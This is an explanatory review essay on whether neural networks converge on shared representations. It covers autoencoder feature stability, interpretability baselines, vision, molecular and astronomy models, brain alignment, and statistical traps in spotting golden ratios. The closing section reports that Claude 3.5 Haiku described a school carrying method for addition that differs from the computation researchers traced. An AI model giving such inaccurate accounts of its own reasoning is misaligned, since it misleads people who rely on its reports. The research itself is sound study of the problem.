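In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, perhaps because the autoencoders had fewer features and the test compared only the decoders'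 directions.

Removing the stable features hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that even the unstable features reflect something reproducible. A classifier that learned to recognize unstable features by their directions in one autoencoder worked almost as well on another, suggesting that these features lie in similar regions. Autoencoders trained from different seeds may divide the same region differently.

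This is a weaker kind of agreement than sharing individual features. By one measure, the unstable directions occupy about 60% as many dimensions as the whole layer. An unrelated subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so high overlap between such regions is partly due to chance. The classifier is better evidence because it has to distinguish the unstable directions from the stable ones.

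### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers often judge features by whether a language model can describe them. In a typical test, one model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied such a test to autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but differed more clearly for small models. Earlier work had found a clear difference for transformers with a single layer.

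As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance. So the test does detect a consistent relationship between a feature and the text, but that relationship can exist without the network learning anything. A random network still turns each word into a consistent set of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "Tuesday", and that feature is very easy to describe.

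Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, which fits the idea that these layers represent more abstract properties. In random models the spread was generally lower and did not increase in this way. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess models, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

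Given these results, a high interpretability score does not prove that a network has learned a feature, though many features may still be learned. The same problem affects comparisons across models, because two random networks that read the same text could have matching features for "Tuesday". A study that matches autoencoder features therefore needs untrained networks as a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues' rotation probably serves this purpose for neurons, because the neurons of a random network are already arbitrary mixtures and should do no better than the rotated ones.

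### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoder rather than the network. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was a weighted sum of about 20 of these features. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 features and were given the correct target for how many should be active.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered three. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features, even when the data were made to suit it.

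Nearly all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

The test also suggests that agreement between seeds is not enough to show that the features are correct. TopK recovered the most features in this test, although Paulo and Belrose found it less stable across seeds than the ReLU design, which the test didn't include. Every run could also agree on the wrong feature, such as a single direction for French legal text.

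Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and trained autoencoders with some parts random. One version had fixed random directions in its decoder. Another could adjust these directions but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starts. The last had a fixed random encoder, which largely determines when each feature is active. For BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

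| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on finding a concept. On automatic interpretability, the best partly random version scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90.

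#### How random were they?

The interpretability result comes from the version whose decoder directions must stay near their random starting points, but this version can still learn a good deal. For example, the sum of 0.8 times the starting direction and 0.6 times a useful perpendicular direction satisfies the limit, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, and has a similarity of 0.6 with the useful direction. The encoder can also learn freely, and it determines when a feature is active. The interpretability test depends on this activity, so restricting the decoder leaves most of what the test measures unaffected. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

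Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which caps the useful direction's share at 0.31. The score for finding a concept fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for editing a fact fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Scores on these two tests seem to depend little on the exact directions.

The difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably not just noise in the test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one fixed autoencoder five times and calculated that a gap of 0.016 between two single scores would be reliable. That calculation doesn't include variation from retraining the autoencoder, and Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability for only one training run. They used three training seeds for the other tests, in which the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction,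 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts.

Trained autoencoders are thus usually better than partly random ones, but often by surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, and explicitly not as a verdict against autoencoders. Chanin also criticizes two other common benchmarks, because scores on them got worse as the autoencoders trained.

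#### A test of what features do

Better tests might separate trained features from random ones more clearly. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, describes a test that random directions fail, though not as a response to Korznikov and colleagues. Li trained autoencoders from different seeds on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test removes one feature's contribution from a layer, runs the rest of the model, and records how the output changes. It then does the same with the matching feature from another seed. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

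Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second autoencoder had fixed random directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

A short calculation shows how strict the test is. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ the similarity of when and how strongly the features are active, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between their contributions at the layer, relative to the first contribution, is

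$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

This is smallest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. Halving the difference reduces its square to 0.25, so $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. The formula applies to the edited layer, not the output, but Li found that the layer's result correctly predicted the output's for at least about 99% of pairs.

Among a few thousand random directions in hundreds of dimensions, even the one closest to a trained feature has a similarity far below 0.87. The random autoencoders were therefore almost certain to fail, and their score of 0% mainly confirms that the test isn't too easy. The usual threshold of 0.7 looks lenient, because at that similarity at least 51% of the squared contribution remains unmatched, even if the two features are always active together. Some features that the earlier studies count as shared may therefore not be interchangeable when researchers edit a model.

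### What 162 vision models have in common

Matching thousands of autoencoder features across many models is hard. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* avoids this by describing each of its 162 models with 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of scores for the same 22,248 photos. One dimension might have high scores for animals and another for red things.

To find the dimensions, the researchers calculated how similar every pair of photos was in each model's last layer before the output. For each model, they then looked for the 50 dimensions, each a list of nonnegative scores for the photos, that best reproduced these similarities. If two photos have high scores on the same dimensions, the model treats them as similar. Because every list covers the same photos, the researchers could compare models without rotating one model's space onto another's. They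 matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one, corrected the agreement for chance by shuffling the photos, and averaged each dimension's agreement across all the other models.

Scores for how reliably single dimensions recurred across models ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even the highest score was well below the median of 0.84 from repeating the analysis on the same model. Most models had some dimensions in the top quarter of all scores and some in the bottom quarter.

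Universal dimensions were much easier for people to interpret. Volunteers recruited online looked at the photos with the highest scores on a dimension and said whether they shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" in 78% of cases for the least universal dimensions and 4% for the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved a shared concept. Universality also correlated with how well a dimension separated object categories, such as cats and chairs, at 0.63.

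Universal dimensions were no more important to the models themselves than model-specific ones. Removing either kind worsened the reconstruction of a model's similarities by about the same amount. In Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders, by contrast, the reproducible features carried most of the signal. The two studies measure different things, since the first compares models and the second compares repeated descriptions of one model, but together they show that a part can matter in its own network without recurring elsewhere.

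The researchers found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet (correlation −0.04) predicted how universal its dimensions were. The accuracy result fits poorly with Huh and colleagues' finding that more competent vision models are more alike, although the two studies measured both competence and similarity differently. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same task, and training on a larger version of ImageNet made no clear difference.

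Some of these comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. The comparison of training with and without language, for example, used only nine models, and the estimated effect was large but not statistically significant. Narrow training clearly mattered. Networks that each learned a single visual task had low universality, though those trained to recognize objects or scenes scored higher than those trained on simpler image tasks such as removing noise. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with at least 0.102 for similar models trained on varied objects.

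Agreement with monkey brain recordings and human judgments of similarity did predict universality. One explanation is that the models and brains reflect the same visual world. But the photos came from a collection organized into 1,854 object categories, and many of the models had learned to sort photos into such categories, so both the test and the training may favor dimensions based on object concepts. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same when the test used cluttered scenes from another collection, ObjectNet, with a correlation of 0.81. However, those scenes also showed everyday objects, and the researchers suggest trying images with little relevance to people.

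## Whether the shared structure is that of the world

Comparing the 162 vision models only with each other can't show whether their shared dimensions come from the visual world or from people's choice of photos. For example, photographs of fish often show an angler holding a catch. If an image model and a text model both place fish near anglers, they agree and accurately represent photographs and captions, but not fish in general, since most fish are never near an angler.

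### Agreement and accuracy

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that they think the Platonic Representation Hypothesis runs together:

- Separately trained models share a structure.
- The amount of shared structure is growing.
- The shared structure accurately represents the world.
- Its accuracy is increasing.
- It represents the *fundamental* structure of reality.

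The last four claims all depend on the first, but they don't all depend on each other. Models could become more alike without becoming more accurate, for instance if they all learned the same mistake from the same data. Similarity surveys address only the first two claims. Testing the third and fourth requires a standard that doesn't come from the models being compared, such as a molecule's energy or a galaxy's distance.

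Models could agree because they share training data and have similar designs, rather than because they reflect the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues add a less obvious explanation, which is that researchers often want AI systems to reason and perform like people and favor designs that run well on existing hardware. Both habits could push models toward similar representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

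### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares the last hidden layers of 59 models. Some models take the 3D positions of atoms as input, some take protein sequences, and some take SMILES strings, a text notation in which ethanol is CCO. The paper uses a local score, a version of CKA restricted to near neighbors, and a global score based on all the distances between inputs.

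String models and 3D models agreed more on small molecules than any vision and language models did in Huh and colleagues' work. For proteins, sequence models and structure models agreed almost twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and 3D models did for small molecules. The small molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a molecule's string nearly determines where its atoms are. This is close to the idealized world in which two kinds of observation carry the same information.

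The materials models also had to predict energies, so they could be judged against a standard outside the models themselves. Models with smaller errors had representations closer to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Shared data could explain part of this trend. UMA Medium and many of the other models had trained on the collection that supplied the test materials, which could make a model both more accurate and more like UMA Medium. But the trend also appeared among models of increasing size within a single family, so shared data probably doesn't explain all of it.

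The energies come from density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Most of the materials models were trained on energies computed with one version of the theory. If that version has a systematic error, models that reproduce the error will agree with each other and score well. Laboratory measurements would be a more independent standard.

#### Agreement on unfamiliar molecules

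The same study shows that models can have very similar representations and still be wrong. The researchers tested the materials models on molecules from OMol25, which are larger and more complex than the structures most of these models had trained on. Almost all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their representations held nearly the same information.

They measured this with information imbalance. To compute it from model A to model B, they took each input's nearest neighbor in A, found where that neighbor ranks by distance in B, averaged the ranks, and divided by half the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, an average rank of 10 gives 0.02, so A's neighbors are close in B too. An average rank of 500 gives 1, the score unrelated models would get. The score from A to B can differ from the score from B to A, because A can contain all the information in B and more.

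On familiar materials, weak models had high imbalances in both directions, meaning that each held information the others lacked. On the unfamiliar molecules, most imbalances were low in both directions. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models shared a representation that left out features they needed. Models agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials by the global score, but less by the local score.

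On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, models grouped according to their design. In both cases, the models' representations still depended on how people had built or trained them, and Edamadaka and colleagues say that today's models "do not yet encode truly universal structure".

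By contrast, a model called MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other accurate models. The researchers suspect that it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and a model from the main group beat it on a more varied test. However, MACE-OFF was trained on small organic molecules and most of the others on materials, so the difference may simply reflect its training data.

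### Galaxies

Galaxies allow a similar test with models that mostly learned from everyday pictures and text. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) gave observations of galaxies to eleven families of models without training them further. Only two of the families had trained mainly on astronomical data. The paper fitted linear probes to each model's representations of 45,000 galaxies to predict three properties: redshift (how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light, which indicates distance), total stellar mass, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass.

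Larger models generally predicted these properties better. The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.51 for infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope and 0.59 for optical images from a ground-based telescope. Models that did well on one kind of image also did well on the other.

The researchers then asked whether models that recovered more physics also agreed more. They used neighbor overlap and CKA, both calibrated by shuffling.

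| What they compared | Link between accuracy and neighbor overlap | Link between accuracy and CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Models of neighboring sizes in one family | Rank correlation 0.68–0.72 | Not significant |
| Each model with all the others | Rank correlation 0.43–0.46 | Not significant |
| Optical images with another observation of the same galaxies | Significant for both other image surveys and for spectra | Borderline for spectra only |

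The comparison with spectra is the most informative. A spectrum lists a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength, and the model that processed the spectra had not been trained on images. Image models that recovered more physics still matched it more closely in which galaxies they represented as similar, even after the researchers accounted for model family and size. Borrell and colleagues argue that only shared physical content can explain this. But that content could be as simple as a galaxy's overall color, which affects both its image and its spectrum. The models could match on color without representing much else.

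In another test, Borrell and colleagues removed the directions that the probes had used from 21 pairs of models. Agreement fell for every pair, by both measures. Removing random directions did not lower it. This connects the agreement to the measured properties more directly than a correlation does. But a few random directions usually carry little of a layer's variation, so a stricter control would remove directions that carry as much variation as the probes' directions did.

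These results support Gröger and colleagues' Aristotelian version of the hypothesis, since accuracy correlated with shared neighbors but not with shared global geometry. In the molecular models, by contrast, local and global scores for small molecules rose and fell together.

#### Exceptions and selection effects

The DINOv3 family did not follow the pattern. Its smaller models learned by imitating one large teacher model. Larger students were more like the teacher and less like the other families, but they predicted the physical properties as well as smaller students did, or better. Neighbor overlap rose with scale in 51 of 69 comparisons for the other families but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3. The researchers therefore left DINOv3 out of the later tests, including all those in the table, although its students show that accuracy can hold up while agreement with other models falls.

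The physical standard is also limited because it comes from the same kind of light that the models received. Astronomers estimated the three properties by fitting templates to each galaxy's brightness at many wavelengths. Some of the models' shared structure also describes the survey rather than the universe. In every model, the direction for mass partly lined up with the direction for redshift. Borrell and colleagues attribute this mainly to a selection effect, because telescopes detect distant galaxies only if they are bright, and bright galaxies tend to be massive. The probes would pick up some of this correlation from the labels regardless of the model's representation.

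The study still makes it unlikely that the models agree because they all trained on the same galaxy images. Most had seen very few galaxies, and the one family trained mainly on such images fit the general trend, without standing out in either accuracy or agreement.

### Predicting brain activity

Brains offer a different kind of comparison because evolution and experience shaped them without any machine learning. Researchers usually give a model and a brain the same sentences or pictures, then fit a linear map from the model's activations to the activity at each recording site. They use the map to predict responses to new stimuli, and call the correlation between predicted and actual activity the brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent brain-scanning studies of language models, 22 of which used this approach.

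Very different models can get the same brain score. Suppose the activity at some brain site is proportional to the ticket price from the earlier example, $3x_1+x_2$. A linear map can predict it perfectly from either network A or network B, although their hidden units hold different quantities, and the map can ignore any irrelevant units. A representation that varies along many directions also gives the map more directions to combine. Elmoznino and Bonner found that such representations help predict activity in visual cortex, in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*.

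The choice of stimuli can hide differences too. If every party in the experiment had exactly one child, a network that ignored children would predict the activity as well as A or B does, but a party with five children would reveal the difference. This reasoning underlies the strategy of looking for stimuli on which models of the brain disagree, which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

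#### Language models

If brains and models are both converging on reality, better models should predict brain activity better. Several studies in the review support this. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, each doubling of model size raised the score for predicting brain activity by about the same amount.

Lin and colleagues questioned whether this growth reflects learning, because larger models have wider layers, which could raise the score by themselves. They compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child might encounter, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions, and that further improvement in predicting text didn't improve the predictions of brain activity.

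Something beyond width and simple word statistics seems to be involved. Merlin and Toneva controlled for information about individual words and for skill at predicting the next word, and still found a match in the brain's language regions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, although scale and prediction don't fully account for it. The results of Lin's and Hosseini's groups make the trend with capability look less secure than López-Cardona's group concludes. Even a clear trend would not establish the cause, because language models learn from text that people wrote and could come to resemble brains by learning how people organize the world.

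#### Visual cortex

For vision, the trend seems to have stopped. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) collects evidence that networks and brains diverge. Networks explain only about half of the variation in the activity of neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. Work by Linsley, Feng and Serre suggests that networks with more than about 70% accuracy at classifying images predict these neurons less well. Gokce and Schrimpf found that more training data keeps making networks' behavior more like people's, while the match with neurons levels off.

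Another gap, in geometry, appears when researchers reverse the prediction. Muzellec and Kar found that predicting a network's units from neurons is harder than predicting neurons from the network. They conclude that networks represent things that these brain areas do not. Some of the asymmetry could arise because recordings cover only a small sample of neurons. But sampling alone wouldn't explain why the same neurons were better at predicting networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks contain many fragile features that brains lack.

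Mineault thinks this finding is compatible with Chen and Bonner's, that brains share a small set of dimensions with many networks. The shared dimensions carry much of the variation, so they dominate the usual similarity scores. The network's own dimensions are numerous, but each carries little variation, so they barely affect the scores.

According to *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), the distances between visual representations, measured with fMRI, are nearly the same in different people, and a geometric transformation can translate one person's representations into another's. This is far stronger evidence of a common structure than a linear map that predicts half of a neuron's activity. But people also share a body plan and a way of life, so their agreement doesn't prove that the structure is that of the world either.

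The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about how much to infer from brain scores. Mineault argues that the remaining differences between models and brains should become a central object of study. If models were certain to converge on the brain, he notes, neuroscientists could wait for better models. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes treating the models as laboratory organisms that researchers can alter, since nobody built the models to explain the brain.

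A model that perfectly matched a person's brain would also reproduce the brain's mistakes. Ramidi and Scharp describe an old experiment of John Locke's, in which someone warms one hand, cools the other, and then puts both in the same lukewarm water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. The model would reproduce this contrast, even though the water has only one temperature.

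### What similarity scores leave open

Even perfect agreement between models would not show what their representations are about. Suppose three children are 4, 6 and 10 years old and 100, 112 and 136 centimeters tall. One network has a unit that encodes a child's age, and another has a unit that encodes height. Height rises by 6 centimeters a year in this group, so CKA is exactly 1 and the children have the same nearest neighbors in both networks. Neither score reveals that the networks represent different properties. Adding a tall four-year-old to the group would reveal it, because height would no longer rise in step with age.

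*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects this to a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose seeing a dog activates a brain state, but seeing a horse in poor light sometimes activates it too. We want to say the state represents dogs and the horse case is an error. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one should represent "dog, or horse in poor light", and then there is no error. We can't tell from correlation alone which description is right.

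One influential solution is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In an animal, evolution could give the state that function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning and successful use to do so as well, which would mean that states in artificial networks can also represent things. On this view, determining what a state represents requires knowing how later parts of the network use it and how that use helps the network succeed. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying the mechanisms inside models as well as comparing their geometry. Swapping experiments like the one with Germany and France provide some of this evidence, because they show that the receiving model uses the swapped state to produce a particular answer.

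Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' calibration as a practical case of Fodor's problem. The connection is looser than they suggest, because calibration removes chance agreement, and the age and height networks do not agree by chance, even though they represent different things.

#### Co-occurrence and reality

In Huh and colleagues' idealized world, models converge on a record of how often events occur together. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts the mathematics but argues that it does not require a Platonic reality. It offers an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances. In this account, pictures and words correspond because people use them together, within physical limits, and the shared geometry reflects that changing practice at one point in time. If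 so, models trained on text from different decades should differ wherever usage has changed. The galaxy results are harder to explain this way, since human practice did not make a galaxy's spectrum correspond to its image.

Ramidi and Scharp agree that models share a structure but reject the claim that it is fundamental. The word "dragon" has similar neighbors in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, even though dragons do not exist. Words such as "if" and "the" have stable places in language models without standing for anything in the world.

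They also use a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before 2050. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. Someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a definition of "green" as awkward as our definition of "grue". Our everyday categories could be just as awkward to define in terms of whatever is fundamental, so agreement on them doesn't show that they match the world's fundamental structure.

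Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure by saying that people experience the world in certain patterns, which appear in everything people write, photograph and record. Ordinary cameras capture the wavelengths that human eyes can see, usually from human eye level, and audio equipment suits human ears. They also consider whether the shared structure might be peculiar to Earth, with its particular gravity, light and living things, but nobody has data from an alien species to check this.

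### A modest reading of "Platonic"

Huh and colleagues' best reply is that they claimed less than their critics assume. They use "reality" to mean the joint distribution over the events that generate our observations, which is how likely each combination of events is. In a footnote, they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. They add that this may be closer to Plato's intent, because some scholars think the allegory of the cave rejects the idea of a true state of the world.

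On this reading, dragons don't count against the hypothesis, because stories and pictures do put dragons near serpents and a model of our observations should include that. The hypothesis also doesn't require a claim about which categories are fundamental. Landau and Keren accept that it can be read this way, as a claim about shared statistics that leaves metaphysics open. They object that Huh and colleagues invite the stronger reading by also comparing the hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

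The modest claim has its own difficulty because different ways of collecting observations produce different distributions. Fish would appear alongside different things in anglers' photos than in underwater videos. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but notes that researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic object" is. To single out one distribution, Huh and colleagues would need models to keep agreeing as their data become more varied, and to keep matching outside measurements.

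The color study in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" shows how hard it is to tell whether the shared structure is that of the world. Arranging colors by how often they occur together in images gave roughly the same layout as arranging color words by how often they occur together in text. Both layouts also resembled a standard map of color, but that map describes human perception, in which red and violet are fairly similar even though they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. The agreement could therefore come from human vision, which influenced both the design of the cameras and what people wrote about color.

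Ramidi and Scharp suggest building simulated worlds whose true structure researchers know, and generating images, sounds and descriptions from that structure. Researchers could then train separate models on each kind of data and measure how closely the models agree and how accurate they are. They could also plant the same false pattern in every dataset. If the models agreed on it as strongly as on the true structure, researchers could not distinguish the two by agreement alone.

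## Loosely specified patterns and a model's account of itself

A chatbot asked to show that its inner structure follows the golden ratio (about 1.618) could probably write several confident paragraphs about spirals in its layers. Its training text includes plenty of essays that find the golden ratio in shells, temples and faces, and it can imitate them without any information about its own weights.

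A measurement's result has to depend on the thing it measures. The chatbot's answer doesn't meet this condition unless the chatbot has run a program on its weights or activations. Without one, it might describe fractals or π just as confidently if someone asked for those instead. If it has run one, the evidence is the program's output, which other people can check.

Even real numbers from a real network can mislead if the person is free to choose among them afterward.

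### How many golden ratios to expect

Fifty measured quantities, such as the effective dimensions of 50 layers, form 1,225 pairs. Divide the larger number in each pair by the smaller one, and suppose that the ratios run from 1 to 10 and that their logarithms cover this range evenly. The chance that a given ratio lies within 1% of the golden ratio $\varphi$ is

$$\frac{\ln(1.01\varphi)-\ln(0.99\varphi)}{\ln 10}=\frac{\ln(1.01/0.99)}{\ln 10}\approx 0.0087,$$

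or 0.87%. Multiplying by 1,225 gives about 11 golden ratios by chance. Since $\varphi$ cancels out of the formula, we should expect just as many hits for 1.7 or 2.9.

Looking for more constants or allowing a wider tolerance multiplies the hits:

| Constants that count | Hits within 1% | Hits within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi$ | 11 | 53 |
| $\varphi$, $\varphi^2$, $\varphi^3$, $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt3$, $\sqrt5$, 2, $e$, $\pi$, $2\pi$ | 106 | 482 |

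With ten constants and a 5% tolerance, 39% of all the ratios match something.

The even spread is an assumption. If the 50 quantities themselves covered a factor of ten evenly on a logarithmic scale, small ratios would be more common, and we would expect 17 golden ratios instead of 11. Researchers can count the ratios near unremarkable numbers, such as 1.55 and 1.7, and use that count as the null baseline.

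A match is stronger evidence when the ratio was named in advance. Someone might notice in one model that the effective dimension of the middle layer is 1.618 times that of the last layer, and predict the same for other models. A new model then has one chance to match instead of 1,225, and would match by luck only 0.87% of the time. Three independent models would all match by luck about once in 1.5 million attempts. The prediction also has to specify the inputs, layers and tolerance, because any choice left open lets someone search for a match, for example by trying many layer pairs and picking the best.

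Models from one family are not independent, though, and a ratio can recur because their designers chose it. In every size of GPT-2, for example, the feed-forward layers are four times as wide as the residual stream. Narrowing the tolerance is another useful test. Of 11 chance matches within 1%, only about one should remain within 0.1%, while a true golden ratio would still match if the measurements were precise enough.

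### Crystals, lobes and a fractal cucumber

Words such as "fractal" leave even more room than a constant does, because someone has to decide which quantity should repeat and over what range of scales. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, show how much depends on those decisions. They looked for structure at three scales in Gemma 2 2B, mostly among sparse autoencoder features, and used analogies with crystals, brains and galaxies that they call playful and imprecise. The support for the three descriptions differs a great deal:

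| Description | What they measured | Null baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals: related concepts form parallelograms | How well word pairs cluster by relation | None |
| Lobes: features active in the same documents point in similar directions | Match between the two groupings | Shuffled labels and random directions |
| Galaxy: the cloud of features has a power-law shape | Variance along each principal direction | A perfectly round cloud |

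In the classic example of a crystal, the step from "man" to "woman" roughly equals the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched for such shapes among autoencoder features and found mostly noise. They then checked the model's own early activations for known word pairs, such as countries and capitals, and these were usually far from parallelograms too. One reason was that a leading direction encoded word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern".

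The shapes improved after linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the known relation of each word pair to find directions that separate the relations. With enough dimensions, LDA can also separate randomly labeled pairs. A control would shuffle the relation labels before fitting or test the directions on new word pairs. Without such a control, the improvement is weak evidence, and it applies to the model's activations rather than the autoencoder's features.

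Later work supports parallelograms in word vectors. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) adjusted GloVe vectors, which are based on word co-occurrence, to fit 123,454 analogies better. The adjusted vectors better predicted how people and language models complete analogies. This is a useful external benchmark, but it doesn't show that autoencoder features form crystals.

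The claim about **lobes** has much better support. The researchers grouped about 16,000 features by how often they were active in the same 256-token blocks of text, without using their directions. One group was most active on code and mathematics. They then tested whether the groups matched clusters of similar directions, and whether a classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction. The results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above the baselines, respectively, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

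Those figures show how confident we can be that the correlation isn't zero, not how strong it is. With 16,000 features, a correlation of only 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. The study also had no untrained network as a control.

Correlations in the training text could plausibly explain the lobes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks tend to keep correlated features at right angles, but place them close together when space runs out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts, and found that correlations between words can produce clusters of related features. If the same thing happens in language models, separately trained models should develop similar lobes because their texts have similar correlations. Changing which topics appear together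 in the training text should then change the lobes.

**Galaxy.** Li and colleagues compared the cloud's overall shape to a "fractal cucumber". They ranked its principal directions by variance and modelled the variance of the $m$-th direction as a power law, proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$. Using the top 100 directions, they estimated $\alpha$ as 0.47 in layer 12 and about 0.25 in layers 0 and 24. At 0.47, the hundredth direction has about a ninth of the variance of the first.

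The comparison with a round cloud shows that the features favor some directions, but not that they are fractal, because many shapes are neither round nor fractal. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) confirms that autoencoder features in GPT-2 favor some directions too. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted power laws to other dictionaries and found exponents of 0.54 to 0.72. The fits explained about 92% of the variation, but a power-law fit to the first 100 variances would explain about 93% even if they followed $e^{-c\sqrt m}$, which is not a power law.

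Even a clear power law would be weak evidence of anything specific to language models, since power-law spectra also appear in data on proteins and neuron populations. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) offers a stricter null model, in which the data have no structure except hidden factors whose variances follow a power law. Comparing features with this model could show whether they have more structure than that.

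Li and colleagues also tested for clumping, using as their baseline a Gaussian with the same elongated shape as the data. This is a better control, but they describe the result inconsistently. They conclude that the middle layers are especially clumped, yet they report a *reduced* clustering entropy there, and by their definition a higher value means more clumping.

### An explanation that doesn't match the calculation

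A chatbot's account of itself might still contain information that these measurements miss. Addition is a good test because researchers can compare the model's explanation with the calculation it performed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and tracked which features influenced which others.

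The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The school method is correct, but the researchers found that the model used a different one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote and learned to do arithmetic separately during training, so its explanations and its arithmetic can both be correct without being connected.

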